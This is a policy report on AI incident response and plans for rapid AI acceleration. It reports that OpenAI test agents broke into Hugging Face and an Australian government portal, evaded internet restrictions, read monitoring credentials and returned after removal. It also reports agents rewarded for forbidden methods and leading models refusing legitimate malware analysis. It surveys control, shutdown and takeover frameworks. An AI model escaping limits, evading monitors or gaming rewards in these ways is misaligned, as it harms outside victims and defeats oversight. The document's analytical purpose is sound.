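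OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The old plan evidently did not settle these questions well enough. Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts, staff would have had to stop the test on 27 June, because they had established that the alert was genuine. But the rule would have applied only if someone had rated the alert that severe, and people who thought the test could safely continue might not have done so.

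### The response at Hugging Face

The agents entered Hugging Face's main systems on a Saturday, and the company cut them off that Monday. OpenAI took nine days from the break-in to recognise that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had an advantage, since an outsider in a live system is easier to recognise as an intruder than an agent taking a hacking test.

According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), AI helped Hugging Face detect the intrusion, but when the company asked leading models to help analyse it, their safety rules blocked the work because it involved malicious software. The company used GLM, a Chinese model, instead. A rehearsal with a sample of malicious code would have exposed this problem in an afternoon, and Hugging Face could have arranged access to a suitable model in advance. The makers of the leading models could also have given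 known security teams an exemption that they could use at weekends.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then cancelled the affected credentials, hired outside investigators, reported the attack to the police and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week". Only OpenAI could have identified the attacker. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face learned the attacker's identity only after it had gone to the police and publicly disclosed the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent.

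### Eighty-four days to warn Australia

OpenAI told Hugging Face promptly once it knew. The agents gained access to the Medicare portal, run by the agency Services Australia, on 18 June, but OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 84 days later.

The 84-day figure doesn't separate the time OpenAI needed to discover the access from the time it took to tell anyone. But by 21 July OpenAI had begun a wider investigation and publicly admitted that its agents had attacked an outside company, and 51 of the 84 days came after that date. A preliminary warning takes much less time than searching the records of many test runs, and it would have let the agency check its own records and change its passwords. Many organisations delete their logs after a few months, so a victim who hears late may be unable to find out what happened.

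Other companies were also slow. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May, and that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents in training or tests, about half of which reached an outside party. The columnist, who helps run a security company, counts more than 80.

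Freedom Bunker's *Planning For Pitchforks* (2026) reports that some of the companies had used the same outside vendor for tests, and that the vendor notified them in late July. These companies then disclosed their incidents one at a time over seven weeks. The article also traces the Hugging Face attack to the vendor, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of an internal test on its own infrastructure. When companies do share a vendor, though, one mistake can affect all of them, and the vendor's report should go to all the victims.

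### Pausing, restarting and pausing again

After the July attack, OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, moved staff to security work and delayed its training runs. These pauses also affected the release of Astra. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported a call for governments to coordinate a slowdown of risky jumps in capability. According to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026), both companies said they had paused development for safety reasons, then resumed after adding new safeguards.

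Twenty-three days after OpenAI restarted its large run, a research agent evaded the internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Freedom Bunker reports that by 25 September OpenAI had paused training, testing and everyday running of its most capable models wherever tools were involved, while it checked the fixes. Its wider review had also found 53 cases in which users' images ended up on outside image-hosting sites.

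The September incident was far less serious than the one in July. OpenAI disclosed it within five days and paused more kinds of work than it had in August, which an outsider could reasonably see as a company getting better at responding. But the incident also shows that OpenAI had allowed the restart before closing every route to the internet, repeating the mistake of 8 July on a smaller scale. How useful a pause is depends on the tests the company runs before ending it.

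### Ten practices from three agencies

On 16 October 2026, NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance is for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The title uses "super intelligence" because, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order directs agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".

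The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise the operator's rules or security. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable risk of becoming one. By these definitions, OpenAI arguably had a control incident not only in July but also in late May, when an agent reached the internet without permission.

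The ten practices run from preparation through detection, response and recovery to reporting. Several match the failures of the summer closely:

- Companies should agree in advance on warning signs and a way to score severity. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge for themselves how serious the alert was.
- They should keep agents away from the monitoring system. OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, among them credentials for its security monitoring tool.
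- When they stop one agent, they should pause similar ones and check whether those took part.
- Before restarting, they should test that monitors and shutdown controls work, and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
- If an incident happens during training, they should recover in a way that does not teach the model to repeat it. OpenAI found that some agents had received rewards after using forbidden methods.

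The agencies wrote this advice about three months after the attack, so the close match is unsurprising. An incident unlike the one at Hugging Face would be a harder test. The advice that companies should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently is the most likely to apply there too, because it doesn't depend on how the agents do it.

The practices lack numbers. A company should be able to "rapidly" block or end an agent's activity, and should run drills, but someone judging its plan has little basis for comparing the time needed with the time available. A company could claim to follow the practice whether it takes eight minutes or eight hours to stop its agents. The agencies list severity scores among the subjects for future work. Speed is as important, and the record from July could supply a starting figure, since the agents were back on the internet on the day OpenAI finished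 its repairs.

The practices are voluntary, but the National Law Review expects them to become the benchmark for reasonable care, and expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance forms and lawsuits. That could give the practices some force, though mainly after someone has suffered harm.

TechRadar objects that the guidance is for the laboratories and neglects their victims, who were not training agents themselves when an agent attacked them. This is partly unfair, because the agencies do want companies to set up channels for outsiders' reports, notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, and share timelines with the victims' responders. TechRadar's criticism of the definitions is stronger. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies count the agent's actions as instructed, so they do not class the event as mainly a control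 incident. The distinction makes sense for an investigator who has the agent's records, but Hugging Face had none on 16 July and could not have known which kind of incident it was facing.

### When the reporting clock starts

Some governments have set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. Under a California law in force since January 2026, large developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. They have 24 hours to report one that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares these deadlines with the 72 hours in a New York law that takes effect in 2027, and with the European Union's code of practice. The code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for serious, irreversible disruption of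 critical infrastructure.

Whether a report meets these seemingly strict deadlines depends on when the countdown begins. For comparison only, we can treat OpenAI's public statement on 21 July as if it had been its report to each government.

| Deadline | From attribution, 20 July | From the break-in, 11 July | From OpenAI's first security incident, 5 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | Met | Missed by 7 days | Missed by 13 days |
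| European Union, 5 days | Met | Missed by 5 days | Missed by 11 days |
| California, 15 days | Met | Met | Missed by 1 day |

If the reporting deadline runs from when a company understands what its agents have done, OpenAI passes every test. A company that monitors its agents poorly will also pass, because it will discover little, and late. A deadline is therefore useful only if companies also have a duty to monitor their agents. Counting from the first genuine alert would be stricter, but officials would receive too many reports of events that turned out to be trivial. Voluntary near-miss reports, which the three American agencies invite, could fill some of the gap.

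The California law might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. Most of its definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this significantly raises the risk of a catastrophe. Lawyers could still be disputing whether it did when the 15-day reporting deadline passed.

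A column in The Progressive complained in April that companies must report an AI catastrophe but no government body has the power to do anything about it. California's law allows fines for violations, but the state's emergency office cannot use it to order a company to switch off a model. After the Hugging Face attack, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Those powers help establish blame, but throughout July only people working for OpenAI could stop its agents at the source.

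### China's emergency system

Zhang and colleagues describe an emergency system that the Chinese government has built up since the early 2000s, with defined responsibilities, legal backing and the ability to mobilise resources quickly. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In February 2025, the National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, as risks to monitor and prevent.

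In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply the same four phases to AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

The comparison with earthquakes is an apparent affinity, but it is partly useful. Officials who have evacuated a city know how to share information and who may give orders, and they would need both kinds of knowledge in a large AI incident. They have no similar experience of finding copies of a model or telling a faulty alert from a real one. According to Zhang and colleagues, China's current rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and its means of reducing catastrophic risk during model development "remain underdeveloped". They recommend that regulators require companies to adopt frontier safety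 frameworks, which would supply warning signs for the first two phases. Those frameworks have their own weaknesses, as Astra showed, but a state with emergency powers could at least decide for itself when a company has crossed a line.

### Plans for losing control altogether

Researchers have mostly written about worse events than the one at Hugging Face. RAND's 2025 report on preparing for loss of control, by Somani and colleagues, covers situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI". It proposes an emergency preparedness framework that relies on organisations being ready and on coordination among governments, companies and others. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo, sort such events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. They call for wide-reaching emergency plans that are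 easy to carry out, and suggest limiting in advance what an AI system can reach.

The most detailed of these proposals for stopping a runaway system is Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (May 2026). He separates accidental loss of control, such as many agents interacting faster than people can follow, from cases where an AI system deliberately works against human control. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. For deliberate cases, he recommends escalating in planned steps. The first are isolating the system and monitoring it more closely, and the last, for the worst class of cases, is shutting down power supplies even if that causes catastrophic damage.

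A single AI company can halt its own tests much as a stock exchange can halt trading. American exchanges halted trading four times in March 2020, and the halts worked because a few operators controlled all the trading. OpenAI has similar control over its own tests, but nobody has it over copies of a model running on rented computers in several countries.

The July attack also blurs his distinction. The agents coordinated without anyone planning it, which sounds accidental, but they also worked round the controls and returned after the security team had removed them. Gruetzemacher warns that if responders relax containment before removing the threat, they will have to start again. OpenAI relaxed containment too early in this way on 8 July. His framework would have helped with the restart, but it doesn't cover detection and verification, and most of OpenAI's delay came before anyone gave an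 order to stop.

By his definition, the attack was probably not a loss of control, because OpenAI regained control without extreme cost. In Stix and colleagues' scheme it would probably count as a "deviation", the mildest of three degrees. Planners who concentrate on catastrophe may therefore be of little help in the incidents that actually occur, and companies may miss the chance to practise on them.

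Set side by side, the plans differ most in who has the power to act.

| Plan | Who acts | Legal power | Equipment | Drills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's incident plan | On-call staff and security teams | The company's control of its own computers | Monitors and shutdown controls, more widely used since July | Discussion of scenarios |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | AI companies | None, because the practices are voluntary | Companies supply it | Recommended |
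| California's law | Companies report to the state | Fines, but no power to stop a model | A reporting channel | The law does not require them |
| China's system | The state and AI providers | Emergency law, with separate guidance for AI | State resources, plus providers' monitors | Long use in disasters and epidemics |
| RAND's preparedness report | Governments and companies together | Governments would have to create it | Governments and companies would have to supply it | RAND's separate exercises |
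| Gruetzemacher | Companies, then governments | Largely missing for the severe classes | Circuit-breakers, then control of networks and power | A proposal nobody has tried |

RAND's exercises can at least expose the missing authority, because players who have to recommend a response will soon ask which agency may carry it out. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which was run four times with participants playing the senior officials who advise the American president on national security.

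### Whether any response exists

In another RAND study from 2025, Michael Vermeer considers the technical options for responding to an uncontrolled AI system that has spread around the world. Gruetzemacher lists them as other AI systems built to fight it, an internet shutdown, and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would damage electronics over a wide area.

Nobody has demonstrated any of these measures on a global scale, and each could damage the response. Without the internet, responders would lose most of their means of coordinating. An electromagnetic pulse could disable hospitals and water supplies along with the data centres. AI systems that hunt other AI systems would do less damage, but only if they were reliable, which would be hard to assume after an unreliable AI system had started the incident. Gruetzemacher adds that a contained system might leave dormant copies on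 scattered devices, so even a successful shutdown might have to last a long time.

A government that promised to defeat a rogue AI by these means would be writing a fantasy document. The RAND study instead assesses what means exist before anyone relies on them, the kind of calculation that nobody at Alyeska did. Its finding that these means are poor strengthens the case for stopping agents while they are still inside one company's computers, where the means to stop them do exist. It also supports Gruetzemacher's advice to make food, medicine and power supplies more resilient, since officials will hesitate to order a shutdown that they expect to kill people.

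### Rehearsing the political aftermath

On 9 October 2026, a week before the agencies published their practices, Axios reported that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had been privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). The executives think the most likely trigger is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many insiders told Axios that they expect a major event within six to twelve months.

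The planning includes worst-case scenarios, but Curi writes that it focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Companies expect the public to turn against them and Democrats to move quickly to restrict AI. The companies want to shape the laws that politicians will consider in response.

OpenAI told Axios that it runs exercises in which "teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". It said the scenarios "are not treated as inevitable" and help it prepare for various circumstances. Anthropic declined to comment.

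Curi's report doesn't show that the companies neglect practical drills, but OpenAI describes a tabletop exercise, which cannot show how long its staff would take to stop a test. A company's lobbyists can be thoroughly prepared for the aftermath of an incident even if its engineers have never practised responding to one, and only the engineers' readiness would protect a bank or a water company.

Preparing for the politics is legitimate. Legislators working in a panic write bad laws, and The Progressive's columnist, a critic of the industry, also wants emergency legislation ready in advance. The disagreement is over who drafts it. Companies know most about how their models behave and where they could be stopped. But they also have an interest in rules that leave them in business, and, as Freedom Bunker points out, they may argue that the public needs their products as a defence against the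 same dangerous abilities. If Congress waits until a catastrophe to work out who may order a shutdown and how, the companies' draft may be the only one available.

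## Plans for a rapid acceleration of AI progress

Unlike an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face, AI acceleration gives people no culprit to look for and nothing to switch off. If AI systems take over more and more AI research, several companies may have very good results for several quarters in a row without anyone breaking a rule.

A plan for acceleration has to cover four tasks. Someone has to notice that progress has sped up, and someone with the power to act has to decide how to respond. People then have to slow progress down or adapt to it, for instance by changing laws and strengthening defences faster than they normally would. Finally, the planners need a way to hold rivals to the same course, because a company or country that slows down alone may be overtaken.

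### Why prepare before it starts

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To show how this would affect decisions, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into a single decade. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to choose his reply to Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

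MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the acceleration to a century of normal progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, because people and institutions would not speed up with it. For example, in 2020 the American drug regulator held its key meeting on the first Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly in part because it has to announce such meetings 15 days ahead.

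A sceptic can answer that nobody needs to prepare for most of this, because much cleverer AI will be available to sort it out. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the point for some problems, such as searching for new drugs. They give several reasons why it fails for others:

- Some dangers arrive before the help does. A group could use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country, and the better AI that came later would work for that group.
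- Some preparations are slow whatever the technology. Treaties take years to negotiate, and the politicians and executives in office when the acceleration begins will mostly still be there when it ends.
- Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share.

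I find the argument from slow preparations the most convincing, because it doesn't depend on assumptions about what advanced AI will be like. The argument from a bargain is the weakest, because both sides would have to believe that the eventual winner could still be held to the deal.

They also worry that each step will look modest, so no single advance will persuade people that something serious has begun. They propose agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as the point at which AI does 50 per cent of the work of machine-learning researchers.

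### How long a plan stays current

A planner can estimate how quickly a plan will become outdated. METR measures AI models by their time horizon, the length of task they complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months. Over *m* months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/4), or eightfold in a year. If models can handle 16-hour tasks (two working days) when a company revises its plan, they will handle 128-hour tasks (more than three working weeks) by the next annual revision. OpenAI's framework was sixteen months old when Astra raised the alarm, long enough for a sixteenfold increase at this rate.

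The result depends heavily on the rate. METR's January 2026 table gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would mean a seventeenfold increase in a year. Since 2019, the doubling time was about 196 days, which would mean a less than fourfold increase. METR later corrected its method, which cut some recent scores by up to 20 per cent.

METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. A planner who relies on the time horizon to detect an acceleration may therefore miss its start. A doubling of the time horizon also does not mean that models are twice as dangerous or that research is going twice as fast.

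The same formula can be used in reverse to find when to start preparing. If a safeguard takes *m* months to build and will be needed once models can do tasks of a certain length, work on it has to begin while models can only do tasks 2^(*m*/4) times shorter. For a safeguard that takes one to two years, that is 8 to 64 times shorter. Suppose a government wants equipment for monitoring data centres ready before models can do tasks that take a month of work, or 160 hours. The one-month threshold is invented for this example, but one to two years is a published estimate for building such equipment. The government would have to start when models could do tasks of between 2.5 and 20 hours. Models passed 2.5 hours in 2025, and Mythos Preview came close to or passed 20 hours in the spring of 2026.

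### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a numerical threshold for acceleration, which is met if AI compresses two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic clarified the threshold in version 3.1 after readers pointed out that the earlier wording could mean either a doubling of progress in AI capabilities or a doubling of researchers' productivity.

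Under Amdahl's law, if AI makes a share *s* of the work go *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times faster. In March 2026 the median respondent in a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff estimated their output at about four times what it would be without AI. If that fourfold gain applied to half of the work that limits progress, progress would go only 1.6 times faster. For progress to double, the gain would have to apply to two-thirds of that work. The remaining third might be waiting for experiments to finish or checking what the AI wrote. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, reviewing code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

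The definition based on progress is therefore better, but it is slow to measure. Anthropic needs about a year of data to be confident that two years of progress have happened in one. By then, at the current rate, models would be able to complete tasks at least eight times longer. Anthropic could use a shorter window, but it might mistake one good model for a trend.

Anthropic also does the measuring itself. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and it noted that its own models had made the ratings. That would be halfway to MacAskill and Moorhouse's trigger if leading work meant automating it, but it probably doesn't. Outsiders can't settle the question. The company deserves credit for publishing a figure that might embarrass it, and if published regularly, the figure can at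 least be compared over time.

Anthropic's response at the threshold is much less definite, because the company no longer promises to pause on its own. In June it called for a verifiable way to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development worldwide, and it was cautious about the case for one laboratory stopping alone. It therefore has a fairly good way to detect when the threshold is reached, but depends on others to slow development.

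### Proposals to pace the frontier

In July 2026 employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Criminal Law Library Blog counts more than a thousand signatories, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and elsewhere. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They urged governments to help build the mechanisms for buying time, but did not ask anyone to halt research.

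Asking for the option to slow down is sensible, since people who disagree about whether to do it can still agree that it should be possible. But the signatories left open whether to slow down, who would decide, and on what evidence. An older proposal, *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), is more specific and sets out five steps. Testers evaluate each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work. Other developers are told of the failure and pause related work too. The developers then analyse the danger and add safeguards. They resume only once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

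This scheme covers noticing a danger, slowing down and holding rivals to the same course, but it relies on a model failing a test. That suits a danger such as help with biological weapons. AI progress could accelerate without any model failing a test, so developers would need a trigger based on the pace of research across companies.

In June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that institutions are too slow. He compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators who work inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his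 company would match it. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

Embedded evaluators could fix the main weakness of Anthropic's threshold, because someone other than the company could check the figures while research is under way. How much they help will depend on whether they can see internal models and whom they may tell about their findings. If an evaluator found that research had tripled in speed but had signed an agreement not to disclose it, they could not warn anyone outside the company.

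The second step is harder because competition law in most countries forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a pact to slow down resembles such an agreement. The companies would probably need a government to permit the pact or order them to slow down.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies agreed to meet regularly, set safety standards and maintain four layers of control, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists:

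1. Controls during training and use that cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and stop models from getting into systems where they don't belong.
2. An internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and fixes it if not.
3. Outside auditors who assess the same thing independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that reads the audits and makes sure that someone acts on them.

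These would have been useful at OpenAI in the summer, when staff had monitors but had not connected them to the tests that went wrong. The fourth layer is the best, because it puts someone in charge of following up, which British officials failed to do after their pandemic exercises. The accord's obvious gap is that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". Avani Desai, who runs an audit firm, also complained in *Schellman CEO* (2026) of a "giant loophole" and asked who audits the auditors. Her firm sells the kind of assurance she was writing about, but the question is fair, because the Nimrod's safety case was flawed even though it had an independent adviser.

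The accord's larger gap as a plan for acceleration is that its four layers cover only whether models are under control, not how quickly the next ones arrive. A company could satisfy every auditor while AI made its research ten times faster. The signatories never claimed that the accord covered acceleration, so it would be unfair to call it a fantasy document on that subject. It could become one if people took the words "super intelligence" in the title to mean that somebody had planned for acceleration.

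The framework's legal effect may grow. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. Under an order Trump signed the same day, his science adviser has until late November to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence". A definition would at least be a first step toward a trigger, although only Congress could put it into law.

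### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have more of the relevant power than any company. According to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, they agreed during President Xi's visit to Washington in September to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and to open a channel for AI-related incidents. Official AI talks had resumed in May after a gap that began in 2024. The two governments use different names for the new talks, which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

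If AI agents from one country break into systems in the other, officials can use the incident channel to explain what happened before anyone mistakes it for a government attack. The channel gives no one the power to slow AI progress, and the dialogue so far commits the two governments only to talk.

Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union started with a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed their first agreement limiting long-range missiles in 1972, by which time each could count the other's launchers by satellite. AI research is harder to count, but *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could probably verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special-purpose hardware in the data centres and a separate centre, trusted by both sides, that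 could check computations without revealing their contents. Rules for small AI devices, especially weapons, face much greater political obstacles.

### Plan A

The most complete plan comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit with no power to carry it out. The project is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI race goes badly wrong. On 9 July 2026, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, it proposed that governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly everything, until 2040. In the project's scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. The project describes its plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as "a recommendation, not a prediction".

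Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The American president proposes a joint regime to China, and China accepts because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. The rest goes roughly like this:

1. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips. Few companies design or make them, so this is the easy part.
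2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that big data centres use. The project estimates that they would find 98.5 per cent.
3. They move the chips into licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can see what the other is doing.
4. Companies go on training models, but only up to a ceiling that both countries raise together, and they have to open their research methods to everyone.
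5. In the mid-2030s progress stops for several years at about the level of the best human experts, and those systems work on making more advanced AI safe.

To stop either side from cheating, America would put its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where the other could destroy them. Each side's chips would also stop working unless the other kept sending them coded permission to continue. The proposal's name for this is Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

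The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, and Alexander thinks it would take one to two years to get ready. He also admits the largest assumption, that America makes only good decisions. Foreign governments in the scenario behave as they normally would. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, places the scenario "halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty".

The authors are unusually open about the odds. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* quotes their estimate that a secret project of the kind they describe has about a 10 per cent chance of reaching the level of top experts undetected before 2040. They put the chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades by then at about 50 per cent. The chance of avoiding both is therefore about 40 to 50 per cent, depending on how much the two overlap, and this assumes that a wise American government has already signed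 the treaty. These odds are not reassuring, although a broken deal need not end in disaster.

### The danger of stored-up computing power

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, supports the basic idea but argues that the plan could make a failure much worse. Under the deal, software progress pauses just before an intelligence explosion while the stock of chips keeps growing, about a hundredfold by 2033 and a hundredfold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power would make an explosion five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would go 5² = 25 times faster than without the deal, so one that would have taken a year would take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would go 5⁴ = 625 times faster and take about fourteen hours.

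The plan then depends on destroying the cheat's data centres at once. The breach would have to be detected within days at most, and the attack would have to get past whatever defences the cheat had prepared. Davidson worries most about whether anyone would choose to attack. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking. Here it would discourage the other side from punishing the cheat. If America broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, America would destroy China's. Under Plan A, China would have a little over half as much computing power as America in 2040. After mutual destruction, each would be left with what it had in storage, and China would have a tenth as much as America. To enforce the deal, a Chinese leader would have to accept that, along with the loss of factories and robots on which much of the economy depended.

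Davidson suggests that very reliable AI systems might order the strikes without human approval. This would prevent hesitation, but the strikes would then depend on automatic judgements in an unprecedented crisis. His other suggestion seems better to me. Governments would freeze the number of chips first and let software improve slowly, because it is much easier to build more data centres later than to persuade anyone to demolish them. He concedes that software is more likely to leak to secret projects and that the resulting models may be harder to understand.

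The usual defense of Plan A against such problems, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, is that the status quo is worse. That holds if a runaway acceleration is coming anyway. If limited computing power would have prevented one, Plan A could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist, so the case for it depends on how likely a runaway acceleration is without the plan.

### Six questions about five plans

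| | Anthropic's threshold | Pacing proposals | White House accord | US-China dialogue | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Anthropic | Companies, then governments | Six companies | Two governments | The US and China, then others |
| Authority | Control of its own research | Each company's own promise | No one can enforce it | To talk | A treaty that nobody has negotiated |
| Trigger | Two years of progress in one | None agreed | None for speed | An incident, for the channel | The deal itself, then agreed ceilings |
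| Means | Safeguards and published reports | Embedded evaluators, later a joint slowdown | Controls, audits, a board committee | Meetings and an incident channel | Chip tracking, inspections, destruction of data centres |
| Test | The company's own measurements | Not yet | Audits to come | Not yet | Worked through on paper |
| Stated limits | Voluntary, no promise to pause alone | An option to slow, not a halt | Voluntary | No commitment to slow down | A recommendation, with even odds of collapse by 2040 |

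Anthropic has defined a trigger but few actions to follow it, while the AI Futures Project has described actions that no one is in place to carry out. Combining the two would be difficult, because a threshold measured inside one American company would not persuade the Chinese government, and Chinese inspectors in an American data centre could not tell on their own whether AI was doing the research. Embedded evaluators would come closest to filling this gap, if both governments trusted them.

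The row for tests has the fewest entries. None of the plans requires the decision-makers to practise making the decision, although RAND has tried something similar.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" games

RAND runs games about crises after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (Arnold, Doll and colleagues, 2026) describes seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played the senior members of the president's National Security Council. In the scenario, China ran a propaganda campaign that exploited Americans' anger about lost jobs and unsafe AI and then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

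Players thought the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses would probably be too weak or too slow. They struggled to work out who was responsible in time to act, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart. State and local officials could be the first to face such a campaign, without good communication with Washington or enough understanding of the systems under attack. Allies had no ready way to jointly name the attacker. Based on the players' discussions, RAND recommended that the government learn more about frontier AI development, clarify who has authority, write response playbooks and form partnerships with AI developers before a crisis.

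Several of these gaps would matter just as much in an acceleration. A government that doesn't know what is happening inside the laboratories can't tell that research has sped up, and a president who doesn't know which agency has the authority to act will lose time finding out. But the games are weak evidence about a runaway acceleration, because the players had an enemy to respond to. In an acceleration they might have only a chart and a company's assurance that everything was fine, and their hardest choice would be whether to interrupt something that was making the country richer. Seven short games with no sitting officials also can't show how a real council would decide. It would be cheap to run a game that opened with an evaluator's report that research had doubled in speed and asked the players to find a legal power to respond.

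### People who doubt the explosion

Many people think this kind of acceleration is unlikely, and they have good arguments. Anthropic itself describes a future in which the trend stalls, because exponential curves turn out to be S-shaped or because chips and energy run short. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the company considers a stall unlikely because it has seen no flattening so far. This is weak evidence, because the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential.

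Amdahl's law gives the doubters a more precise argument. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, that share would have to be at least 90 per cent of everything that limits progress for research to go ten times faster. The rest includes experiments on chips. A cleverer system may waste fewer of them, but its designs don't make them run faster. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that powerful methods take decades to spread through an economy, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. They would rather make society resilient than try to control a hypothetical superintelligence.

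MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that they can't be sure either. Part of their forecast rests on the growth in computing power used to train leading models, about 4.5-fold a year, but the plausible range for 2022 to 2024 runs from 1.5-fold to nearly 12-fold. They argue for preparing anyway, because it takes few resources compared with the harm it could prevent, and because it will be too late to start once the danger is visible.

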